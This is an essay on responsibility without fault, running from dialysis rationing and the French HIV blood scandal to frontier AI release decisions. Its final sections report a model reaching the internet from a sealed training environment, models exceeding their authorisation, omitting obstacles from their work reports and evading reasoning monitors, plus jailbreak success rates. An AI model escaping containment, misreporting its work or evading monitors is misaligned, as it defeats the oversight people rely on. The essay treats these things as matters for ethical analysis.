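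Kidney dialysis was one of their examples. In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle had more patients than machines, and a committee of local citizens chose who would be treated. Many Americans were appalled to learn that the committee considered factors like a patient's job and churchgoing. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it.

Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that every way of choosing the recipients violates something people value. A market favours the rich, a committee has to rank people's worth, and a lottery ignores differences that seem important. Societies therefore tend to keep one method until its faults become intolerable, then switch to another. The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that leaving such choices to automated systems may have some benefit. People may also treat the shortage as a fact of nature, even though somebody decided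 how many machines to buy.

The same is true of vaccines. Suppose the health minister has enough doses for only 600,000 of the country's million people, and the vaccine protects only those who receive it. About 190 people will die instead of 50. The public will argue about whether old people or nurses should go first, and the minister may truthfully say she can't vaccinate everyone this winter. But the 140 extra deaths result from an earlier decision about how many doses to order, and whoever made it should have to explain it. The explanation may be good, since a government that stockpiled enough of everything would have no money left for schools.

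In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), Nussbaum gives officials a reason to look back in this way. She distinguishes the "obvious question", which is what to do, from the "tragic question", which is whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis is a way to answer the obvious question. An analyst who uses it to compare two policies can find the better one without noticing that both are outrageous.

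The tragic question can also change which policy an official chooses. Nussbaum thinks that every citizen is entitled to a minimum level of goods such as life, health and education. In *Nussbaum* (2009), Stein, a utilitarian critic, quotes her as saying that if some options violate a fundamental entitlement and others do not, there is an "extremely strong case" for ruling out the first kind. Suppose the programme that makes the vaccine from ten people's livers left 45 people dead in total, compared with 50 under the ordinary programme. An analyst who counted only deaths would recommend taking the livers, but Nussbaum would rule out that option before comparing the death tolls.

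Sometimes every option violates an entitlement. Nussbaum gives the example of poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need the children's earnings. If the family would otherwise go hungry, sending a child to work may be the right answer to the obvious question. But the child still loses an education she was entitled to, and asking the tragic question leads us to ask why her parents had to choose. The state of Kerala made the choice less harsh by offering flexible school hours and free midday meals.

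An official who believes that the best available choice leaves nobody with a complaint has less reason to look for other options. A good analyst would have listed flexible hours from the start, as an economist could object, but analysts compare only the options that somebody has thought of.

Stein's objection is harder to answer. Nussbaum wrote that if the list of entitlements is well designed, a conflict between them is a sign that society has gone wrong. Stein points out that some people will never live to a normal age, even if a country spends everything it has on them, and that a little more money could nearly always help them slightly. Their claims will therefore compete with other people's even in the richest and best-governed countries. He also complains that Nussbaum gives no principle for deciding between such claims, and that in practice she decides more or less as a utilitarian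 would.

He is right that a conflict does not prove that anyone is at fault. Proving fault requires finding something that somebody could have done earlier without unreasonable sacrifice, as Kerala's government could change its school hours. The missing principle is a serious gap in Nussbaum's theory of justice, but not an objection to asking the tragic question, which was never supposed to replace the obvious one. A hospital director with one dialysis machine and two dying patients has to choose between them by the morning. She can't make that choice by asking whether she will wrong the patient she turns away, though the question may give her a reason to ask the ministry for another machine.

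## Responsibility without fault

Officials sometimes cause terrible harm without doing anything wrong. The vaccination minister who trusted a forged trial, for example, is not to blame when the vaccine kills 1,000 people. But it would be shocking if she told the families she was not to blame and then left for her holiday. It would also be bad, though less so, if the original minister did the same after the programme that killed ten people and saved many more. If neither minister deserves blame, it is not obvious what would be wrong with acting this way.

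### The lorry driver

In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any witness would be sorry it happened. The driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, the regret of the person who caused the harm, which even a passenger in the cab won't share. His friends will rightly try to comfort him by saying he couldn't have stopped. But Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this comfort too readily.

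Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, suggests that we have these doubts because we want people to think hard about their part in a death before they declare themselves innocent, and a driver who shrugs it off probably hasn't. This is surely part of the explanation, but not all of it. It would still be chilling if the driver asked only when he could have his lorry back, even if a dashboard camera had proved within minutes that he could not have stopped.

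Unlike the driver, the minister chose a policy that she knew would kill ten people. Williams thought that a person could also feel agent-regret about something she did on purpose, and wish that it had not been necessary without wishing that she had acted differently. This regret is less than the guilt that Walzer asks of politicians with dirty hands, and it suits the minister better because she would be right to order the programme again.

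### What the control principle leaves open

Thomas Nagel's article "Moral Luck" began as a reply to Williams. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Nagel used "moral luck" for cases in which something beyond a person's control affects what he does, and we judge him for it anyway. For example, people think worse of a reckless driver who kills someone than of an equally reckless driver who meets nobody on the road.

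Such judgements conflict with the control principle, which is that no one is blameworthy for what they could not control. If that is right, two people who differ only in their luck seem to deserve equal blame. Nagel thought this was hard to deny but also hard to accept, because luck affects much more than results. A concentration camp officer might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. His character and upbringing were partly luck as well. If we subtract everything he did not control, there may be almost nothing left to judge.

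Officials can know what they owe without solving this problem, because the control principle is about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* states the principle more broadly, as a limit on all moral assessment, but requiring something of a person does not always involve assessing her. If a woman inherits a house whose leaking roof is ruining her neighbour's wall, she has to mend the roof, even though she did not cause the leak, could not have prevented it, and is thought no worse of for it.

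So under this principle the minister whom the forgers deceived is not to blame, but the principle does not settle whether she must explain what happened or who should pay the families. It does not help the original minister, who defends her decision as justified.

### Why the blameless may still owe something

Putting a burden on someone who did nothing wrong requires a reason. Honoré's reason is that acting is like placing a bet. When Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938, he knew that people would judge him by how it turned out, and Honoré thinks everyone is in this position in less spectacular ways. He argues that because people take credit for good results, they must take "the rough with the smooth" and can't disown bad ones.

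This account of outcome responsibility fits politicians well. If the vaccine had ended the epidemic, the minister would have accepted the country's thanks, even if she owed much of her success to a mild strain of the virus. So she has to accept the 1,000 deaths as her doing too. Honoré adds that this kind of discredit need not be moral. Fans blame a footballer for missing an open goal without thinking he is a bad man.

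One objection is that some people's bets nearly always go wrong, through poor judgement or hard circumstances, so the arrangement benefits only those who earn more credit than discredit. Honoré replies that even the losers gain from it, because it also makes other people responsible for harming them. They would also lose their sense of themselves as people if they had to see their lives as a series of things that happened to them. The reply is easier to accept when applied to ministers, because they can decline the job.

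Harm to outsiders is a harder case for Honoré. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, writes about people who contributed to climate change before anyone could blame them for it. She points out that making blameless people pay is usually justified by a shared practice they live under, such as strict liability, which requires payment for harm without proof of fault. A government shares no such practice with the foreign patients whom its trade sanctions deprive of medicine. But it hoped to gain from the sanctions, so Honoré can still say that it should not leave the patients to bear all the losses.

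Wolf (2001) changes the lorry driver example in *The Moral of Moral Luck*. Two truck drivers have carelessly put off a brake check. A child runs in front of one truck and dies. The other driver gets home safely and later reads about the accident. Wolf thinks the drivers are equally blameworthy, because they were equally careless, and that others should judge them equally. But it would be appalling if the driver who killed the child took it as calmly as the other did. It would also be a little disturbing if the lucky driver had nightmares about a child he never met.

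Wolf explains this by a virtue for which she can't find a name. It is a willingness to accept more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than an impartial observer would assign. Someone who has it will offer to pay for a vase she broke, even if it isn't clear that she was at fault. The head of an agency may offer to take the blame for harm that resulted from the agency's practices. Wolf thinks this is close to generosity, but generosity can't be all of it, because an offer from a bystander to pay for the vase would be generous and slightly puzzling, while we expect one from the person who broke it. She thinks that people who care only about what they willed are trying to withdraw from a world in which everybody affects everybody else by accident. (Adams has a similar interest in how a person should conduct herself after a bad outcome, rather than in how others should treat her.)

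Some people are much quicker than others to accept more than their share of responsibility. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, raises the familiar concern that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort people's views of what their share is. In a health ministry, a conscientious junior official might apologise for a disaster while her confident superior says nothing. Wolf can reply that the virtue she describes means accepting the right amount of responsibility, so neither official has it. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone work out the right amount. Attaching the duty to an office would be safer, because less would then depend on the holder's temperament.

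David Enoch, who argued that a state's intentions have no moral weight of their own, later wrote about a duty of this kind in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). He says that people are responsible for their own actions whether they admit it or not, but that he cannot make himself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too remote from anything he has done. He places the uncontrolled consequences of one's actions, the behaviour of one's young children and the actions of one's country between these two cases. He thinks people are not responsible for these things at first but can become responsible by *taking* responsibility, and that they sometimes have a moral duty to do so.

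A person can have a duty to take responsibility for a harm without already being responsible for it. A man who has a duty to adopt his orphaned niece does wrong if he refuses, but he is not a guardian who has neglected a child in his care. Similarly, a new health minister who refuses to deal with the results of her predecessor's programme fails in a duty, but it would be odd to call her responsible for deaths that occurred before she took office.

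Enoch's account is therefore useful for explaining the responsibility of successors, and of citizens who had little influence on what their government did. It is less convincing about a minister's own policies. The families of the ten can demand an explanation from the minister who ordered the programme whether or not she has agreed to be responsible for the deaths, and Honoré's account explains this better.

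### "Responsible but not guilty"

In 1985, French transfusion centres were still giving patients blood that carried HIV. Le Monde's *Trois ministres en procès* (1999) counted 1,799 people in France who had developed AIDS after a transfusion and 582 haemophiliacs who had developed it from contaminated clotting products. About three quarters of them had died. France had half of Europe's recorded transfusion cases, largely because its centres had collected so much blood from high-risk donors, including prisoners.

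The American company Abbott applied to sell its HIV test in France on 11 February 1985. Its French competitor, Diagnostics Pasteur, applied seventeen days later. On 12 March, a government epidemiologist warned that if a recent survey of donors was representative, all products made from pooled Parisian blood were probably contaminated. At a meeting on 9 May, a scientific adviser to the prime minister said that the American test might capture much of the French market, and the prime minister's office asked the national laboratory to hold back Abbott's application a while longer. Pasteur's test was approved on 21 June and Abbott's on 24 July. Donor screening became compulsory on 1 August.

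Manufacturers could also inactivate the virus in clotting products by heating them. In May 1985 the director of the national transfusion centre told his colleagues that all the centre's batches were contaminated, but the centre kept distributing unheated products while it had stocks. The state health insurance paid for these products until 1 October. A court-appointed expert later estimated that nearly 300 of that year's infections were avoidable.

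Georgina Dufoix was minister of social affairs at the time, and a junior minister for health served under her. Le Monde quotes her as saying on television in 1991 that she had been part of a long chain of men and women who underestimated the risk, but that she did not feel guilty. The French public remembered this as "responsible but not guilty".

The phrase is not contradictory. The minister whom the forgers deceived could truthfully say the same. But Dufoix was judging her own case, and she assumed that nobody could fairly have expected her to act sooner, which the victims disputed. Her reference to a long chain of people also made her own part seem too small to be worth examining.

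The responsibility that she did accept seemed to have no consequences. *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility, which are accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Dufoix denied that she was at fault, and her statement promised the families nothing. She had left the ministry by then and could not pay them, but she could have offered a full account of what she and her advisers had known each month. (Parliament passed a law creating a general compensation fund on the last day of 1991.)

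Each account of responsibility without fault gives a reason to expect more of Dufoix. If a French test had dominated the market, her government would have taken some of the credit, so on Honoré's principle it could not treat the infections as mere bad luck. Someone with Wolf's virtue would have tried to do more for the victims than an observer could have demanded. And if Enoch is right, Dufoix had a duty to take responsibility for some of what her subordinates did, which requires more than saying she was responsible. But these accounts can't show that she was blameless, and many people thought somebody in the government had been at fault.

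In 1999 the Court of Justice of the Republic, where three judges sit with twelve members of parliament, tried three former ministers for manslaughter. As The Independent reported, the court cleared Laurent Fabius, the former prime minister, and accepted that he had sped up testing. It acquitted Dufoix but reprimanded her for incompetence. It convicted Edmond Hervé, the former junior health minister, over two cases but did not punish him, partly because years of public accusation had deprived him of the full presumption of innocence.

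The victims were outraged but not very surprised. They could not join the case as parties, and most of the judges were politicians themselves. The court was probably right that manslaughter requires more than having been in charge. But a criminal trial had become the victims' main chance to learn what the ministers had done, so an acquittal looked like a ruling that the ministers had nothing to answer for.

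Other courts handled compensation. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had held in 1993 that the state was at fault for acting too slowly. In the case of a patient who received infected blood during an operation in January 1985, the Conseil d'État (1995) went further and held that a public transfusion centre could be liable without fault. A patient could then receive compensation without proving anything about Dufoix, but would not learn from the case why the government had delayed the test.

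### Lord Carrington's resignation

Under the British convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, which makes it harder for them to blame a long chain of other people. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, explained the convention to Parliament in 1954, after officials mishandled farmland at Crichel Down, in Dorset. He said a minister need not defend a mistake that he neither knew of nor approved, but must still tell Parliament what went wrong and account for it, because his officials can't do so themselves.

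The convention does not normally require a blameless minister to resign, and few have done so. The most famous example is Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, who resigned on 5 April 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. He thought much of the criticism of his department was unfounded, but said he had been responsible for its policy and it was right for him to go. Two other Foreign Office ministers resigned with him.

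An official inquiry under Lord Franks reported the following January that the government could not have foreseen the invasion on that date and did not deserve blame for Argentina's decision to invade. Carrington had argued against withdrawing HMS *Endurance*, the naval patrol ship in the area, and the decision to withdraw it may have encouraged Argentina to think that Britain had lost interest. The inquiry did find that the Foreign Office should have paid more attention to Argentina's hardening attitude, so Carrington may have been partly at fault, but he resigned without waiting for the inquiry's findings.

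People often admire Carrington for the same reason that they despised Dufoix's phrase. Like her, he thought he was not to blame, but he gave up an office he valued without first asking the public to agree that he was blameless. He also had a practical reason to resign, because the country was about to fight a war and needed a foreign secretary whom Parliament trusted. That reason would have applied whether or not the criticism was fair.

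This does not mean the vaccination minister should resign over the ten deaths. She predicted them, her policy worked, and her successor might be worse at the job. The minister who trusted the forged trial has more reason to consider resigning, because the public may refuse the next vaccine she recommends.

### Paying for vaccine injuries

The United States compensates people for nearly the same kind of harm as the ten deaths. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. People with claims about covered vaccines must first file them with the programme, against the government, and don't have to prove carelessness. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the programme. By 2025 it had decided about 25,000 claims, found that about 12,000 qualified for compensation,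 and paid out more than $5 billion. That is roughly one successful claim for every million doses distributed in recent years, so the invented vaccine, which kills ten people in a million, is far more dangerous than the real ones.

The programme pays 250,000 dollars to the family of each person who dies. The ten families would receive 2.5 million dollars in total, which a charge of 2.50 dollars for each of the million people vaccinated would cover. Honoré's principle gives a good reason to fund the payments this way, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the minister was right. Everyone vaccinated took the same small risk in return for protection, and those for whom it turned out well can compensate the families of the ten who died.

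Suppose, however, that the fatal reaction looks like ordinary heart failure, and that 15 people would have died of heart failure that month anyway. There are then 25 bereaved families, each with a 40% chance that the vaccine was the cause. If each family had to prove that the vaccine probably caused the death, all 25 would lose, including the ten for whom it did. The American programme deals with this through a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the injection, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. A rule like this could compensate all 25 families at a cost of 6.25 per person. Fifteen families would receive money for deaths that the vaccine did not cause, but that seems better than refusing the other ten.

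Voyiakis thinks insurance schemes may also change what individuals owe. He compares them to safety features in cars, which make it less important for drivers to be highly skilled. New Zealand's public scheme compensates people for accidental injuries and largely replaces lawsuits over them. Voyiakis suggests that where such a scheme exists, taking personal responsibility may be optional for an injurer.

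This argument is convincing about money. If the fund has paid the ten families, the vaccination minister need not sell her house to compensate them. But Williams's test shows what a fund may leave out. Suppose the lorry driver hears that an insurance company has already compensated the child's parents. If that settles his unease, he was concerned only that they should not bear the cost. If he still feels he has to do something himself, he was uneasy about having killed their child. The ten families might likewise accept the money and still want to hear from the minister.

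About 60% of the American programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. People get money faster through these settlements, but the government does not admit in them that a public programme hurt anyone.

### What officials can owe without blame

A blameless official can owe several things. The minister who trusted the forged trial is a good example:

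- Explanation: she should tell the public what she knew, why she trusted the trial and how the forgery escaped notice.
- Apology: she should acknowledge to the families that her order led to the deaths, and say that she is sorry, without pretending that she was careless.
- Repair: the state should compensate the families and treat anyone who is still ill, and then try to recover the money from the forgers.
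- Reform: she should change the way the ministry checks trials, since a forgery that was unforeseeable once is foreseeable the next time.
- Resignation: she should go if she can no longer do the job, for example because nobody believes what she says about vaccines.

The original minister owes the ten families an explanation and an acknowledgement, and she should see that the state compensates them. She should keep looking for a safer vaccine, but she has no reason to resign. It matters little whether her acknowledgement counts as an apology. Honoré thinks people can owe an apology even for an unavoidable accident. Others use the word only for admissions of wrongdoing, and could ask her to say that she is sorry for the harm her decision caused the families.

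Responsibility without fault may make scapegoating respectable. If officials can be obliged to resign when they are not at fault, a government in trouble can always find one to sacrifice. Carrington's resignation took some pressure off the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whatever his intention. Voyiakis notices a related danger in the lorry driver's case, which is that people may stop looking for the person at fault, such as a mechanic who fitted the wrong brakes, if they are satisfied when the driver takes responsibility.

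This danger comes mainly from treating a resignation as a finding of guilt or as the end of the matter. In Britain, Franks investigated after Carrington had resigned and did not assume that the resignation proved anything. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should learn to respond to people who cause harm by accident without blaming them, and suggests that restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to talk, may show how. The minister could meet the bereaved families in a similar way. She would have to listen to them and answer their questions, but nobody would have to pretend that she had committed a crime.

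The opposite worry is that officials will learn to apologise for everything because apologising carries no risk for them. In 1997 an actor read out a statement in the name of Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, at an event commemorating the Irish famine of the 1840s. It said that those who governed in London at the time had failed their people. According to government papers released in 2021, Blair's aides wrote the statement and issued it before he had read or approved it, because they could not reach him. Honoré thinks that accepting responsibility for the famine could help to reconcile a state with the people it harmed, and many in Ireland welcomed the statement, but Blair risked nothing by it.

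Treating every apology as an admission of fault in court would not solve this problem, because lawyers would tell every minister to stay silent. An English law of 2006 provides that an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence, which makes it less risky for officials to apologise and easier for victims to get an apology. If the minister must also publish the trial documents, answer hostile questions about them in parliament and report a year later on what she has changed, her apology will be hard to fake, even though she has nothing to confess.

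## Deciding to release powerful AI systems

Most of the people who decide whether to release the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems are company leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They choose which systems to train, when their own staff may use them, and when to offer them to the public. A parliament can summon a health minister and make her explain a vaccination programme, but no parliament appointed these company leaders. Officials also take part by funding, permitting or restraining the work.

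Someone who knowingly exposes the public to a risk of death has to justify it to them, whether or not he holds an office. This includes the leader of a company that releases a powerful AI system. If criminals use the system to break into a hospital's computers, patients who have never heard of the company may die. The leader might compare himself to a woman who opens a good bakery and hardly has to justify ruining the old one across the road, but the old baker only loses customers. The company leader may even have more to justify than a minister, since nobody authorised him to decide what risks the public should run.

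### From foreseeable to foreseen

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a system it was preparing. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale of danger. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

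OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, but kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Before a company tests a system, an attack aided by that system may be foreseeable even if no one has foreseen it. Once the company's leaders have published results like these, they do foresee such an attack. They foresee a risk rather than a definite number of deaths, so they are not quite in the position of the minister who knows that ten people will die. But if criminals later use Astra to shut down a hospital, OpenAI's leaders can't say the possibility never occurred to them, even if they couldn't have known which hospital it would be. They would have to show that the risk was worth taking. If it wasn't, then in the Model Penal Code's terms they were reckless, not merely negligent.

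Publishing a risk assessment also warns other people of the dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, has sections on how the model might evade monitoring and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. An official who has read it can hardly call the dangers it describes unforeseeable.

A rival that never tested its own model has no better excuse for foreseeing nothing than a minister who never read the vaccine trial, so this standard punishes honesty less than it may seem to. Companies will still be tempted to skip testing, since people usually blame recklessness more than carelessness. A government could reduce that temptation by making the tests compulsory, which Amodei proposed in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

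### One release shelved and another approved

In late September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then cut the models off from the internet during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes a statement in which the company called this "the responsible approach".

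OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it is also at the Critical level and exploited recent browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles it met out of reports on its work.

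That is uncomfortably close to the second reason for shelving GPT-6.1. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 may report much more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, and OpenAI found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and it ought to explain why the same general kind of fault helped to stop one release but not the next. It also ought to explain another admission, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, that in some tests the new model is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In September, OpenAI had listed that kind of monitoring among the safeguards that made Astra fit for release.

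In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network that took specialists five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours for about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result shows how much depends on them. Because of this, and because nobody was defending the network, it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model.

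### Was it permissible to release Astra?

A consequentialist would compare the expected results of releasing the model now with those of waiting. Suppose a two-month delay would deprive users of $3 billion in benefits but let the company cut the chance of an attack that does $50 billion in damage from 10% to 2%. The delay would prevent an expected loss of 8% × $50 billion = $4 billion, so the company should wait. If the delay would cut the chance only to 5%, it would prevent an expected loss of $2.5 billion, and the company should release the model now.

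The benefits in this sum include safety, because software owners can use the model to find flaws in their software before criminals do. But the company's gains and losses may differ from the public's. If it expects to earn 1 billion from an early release and pay for none of the damage, it will profit from releasing the model even when waiting is better for everyone else.

Defenders of double effect would first note that OpenAI does not aim at attacks, since its business would do just as well without them. The harder conditions are proportion and care. Walzer asked soldiers to reduce the civilian deaths they foresaw, even at some risk to themselves, and OpenAI did accept some disadvantages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's slower pace in August to GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities and to a break-in by its own agents at another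 company. The safeguards also inconvenience honest customers by making Astra less useful than its predecessor even for permitted hacking work, such as some vulnerability research.

It is harder to say whether the care was sufficient. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including monitoring across conversations, so the true figure should be much lower. A company needs at least a rough estimate of that figure to show that the remaining risk is proportionate.

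The doctrine of double effect would be a weaker defence for a company that released a model early *in order to* learn from real attacks which of its safeguards fail. The attacks would then be useful to its plan, and the company would be using the victims to test its safeguards.

Even if the release was permissible, the people at risk never agreed to it. They are more like the foreign patients deprived of medicine by trade sanctions than like the ten people who chose to be vaccinated. Someone who believes in dirty hands could say that the company wrongs any of them who are harmed, or at least that its hands are spattered, since other people commit the attacks. Nussbaum's tragic question also applies here, because we can ask why a company should have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and falling behind. This is partly because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic helped create the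 dilemma when they started racing each other, much as Anscombe thought the Allies had helped create Truman's.

### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks that opponents of advanced AI overlook the people who will die waiting for it. He considers a system that is far more capable than Astra and might either cure ageing and disease or kill everyone. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, a common comparison, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

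He starts with a simple choice between launching such a system now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

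At a risk of 97%, each person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and will otherwise die at once, for an average of 42 years. Few healthy 30-year-olds would agree to an operation on those terms. Bostrom also tries models in which each additional year counts for less than the one before, and reports that high risks are often still worth taking. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the size of the benefit, and falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years to each life. People of different ages will then disagree about the limit, because a child with 75 years left should accept a risk of up to 21%, while a man of 80 with eight years left should accept up to 71%.

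The more realistic choice is how long to wait for safety research. As a rough rule, another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of success is larger than the share of people who die that year. Suppose the risk is 20% now, and each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. If a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average, the best delay is about three years. Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years.

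However, a constant rate exaggerates how many people will die soon, because most people are not old. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or only about 0.75% of people now alive. At that rate, the best delay in the same example is seven or eight years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and a few years' delay matters much less by comparison. In an introductory note to the online version, he warns that choosing the best date all things considered would involve other important factors.

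In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls both Bostrom's and Amodei's positions accelerationist and finds them abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58, and says Amodei's decisions affect his own chances of reaching 65. The label is not quite fair to either man, since Bostrom often recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it fully, and Amodei has since called for slower progress. But Haggstrom's remark about his age is a reminder that the patients in Bostrom's surgery analogy are eight billion people, many of whom have refused the operation.

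### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued nearly the opposite in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When a technology could threaten humanity's existence, he wrote, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of great benefits. He thought a person may gamble with his own life but not with the existence of humankind. His one exception was that a leader might risk everything to escape a supreme evil, though not to gain a supreme good.

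On this view, Bostrom's comparison to a patient is wrong because humanity is not dying, even though each of us will die. Launching a superintelligence therefore risks something that was not otherwise about to be lost.

That is no comfort to someone who is dying now. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A government that follows Jonas and delays such cures should admit that some people will die because of the delay, just as the minister admits that her vaccine kills. Jonas's rule of preferring the worse forecast is also no clear guide when both forecasts are terrible. For example, it couldn't settle the choice if there were a 5% chance that an engineered plague would kill everyone this century without advanced AI, and a 5% chance that the AI would do so if we had it.

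The rule is more useful as a reason to wait while waiting makes the technology safer, and much less convincing as a reason to wait forever. A government can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, though too late for some people, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably does not threaten humanity's existence, so the rule applies less to its release than to the systems that may follow it. But OpenAI rates Astra as High in "self-improvement", the ability to help build better AI, and Astra is the first model it has released at that level. Someone who takes Jonas seriously would worry more about that rating than about the hacking.

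### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who fear AI and build it anyway can use Jonas's exception. They can say they are not gambling for a supreme good, but trying to prevent the supreme evil of a careless company or a dictatorship getting there first. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we stay out, whoever takes our place will be less careful.
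3. By joining, we will not make the other builders so much more dangerous that we cancel this benefit.
4. It is permissible to join if doing so reduces the total risk.
5. Therefore, it is permissible for us to build it.

Suppose there is room for two leading companies. If a careful company stays out, two careless ones fill both places, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. If the careful company takes one place, with a risk of only 4%, the total falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.96) = 13.6%.

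But if the careful company's success frightens its rival into cutting its tests short, the rival's risk might rise from 10% to 16%. The total risk would then be 1 − (0.84 × 0.96), or about 19.4%, which is slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. Joining reduces the total only if the rival's risk stays below about 15.6%. Premise 1 matters just as much, because if nobody else would have taken the second place, staying out would have left a total risk of 10%, and joining increases it even if the rival changes nothing.

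In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. In the example, if the careless company copied enough of these practices to reduce its risk to 7%, the total would fall to about 10.7%. Amodei admits that the method works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

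Better safety methods may also lead builders to launch systems that are still too dangerous. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish builders should accept larger risks than is rational for humanity, because they give less weight to other people's losses. Suppose a builder will launch a system if the risk is below 15%, although humanity should accept no more than 3%. At a risk of 30%, he waits. If a careful company then publishes a method that cuts the risk to 10%, he launches, and everybody else is worse off than if he had kept waiting.

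Deontologists will reject premise 4. Suppose ten people will have their livers forcibly removed whatever happens. A surgeon who offers to do it because the other surgeon is clumsy is still killing them. The argument can excuse joining a dangerous business only if the business is not wrong in that way. Building AI isn't obviously like taking livers, since it doesn't use anyone's death as a means. But someone who thinks no company may impose a risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it will not accept the excuse that another company would impose a larger risk.

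### George the chemist

In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, who hears the replacement argument from a friend, an older chemist. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His friend can get him a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his friend tells him that the work will go on without him, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it more zealously.

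Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and would find the question easy. He disagreed because he thought people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that George can't treat his deepest commitments as one more thing to trade off whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

The argument is stronger for George than for Anthropic in one respect. He reduces the harm by working slowly. A careful AI company can't do much good that way, because it needs a good product to influence its rivals, and a good product makes those rivals hurry. On the other hand, George's laboratory exists to make weapons, a purpose he rejects, whereas Anthropic hopes to cure diseases, and an employee there may share that purpose while worrying about the risks.

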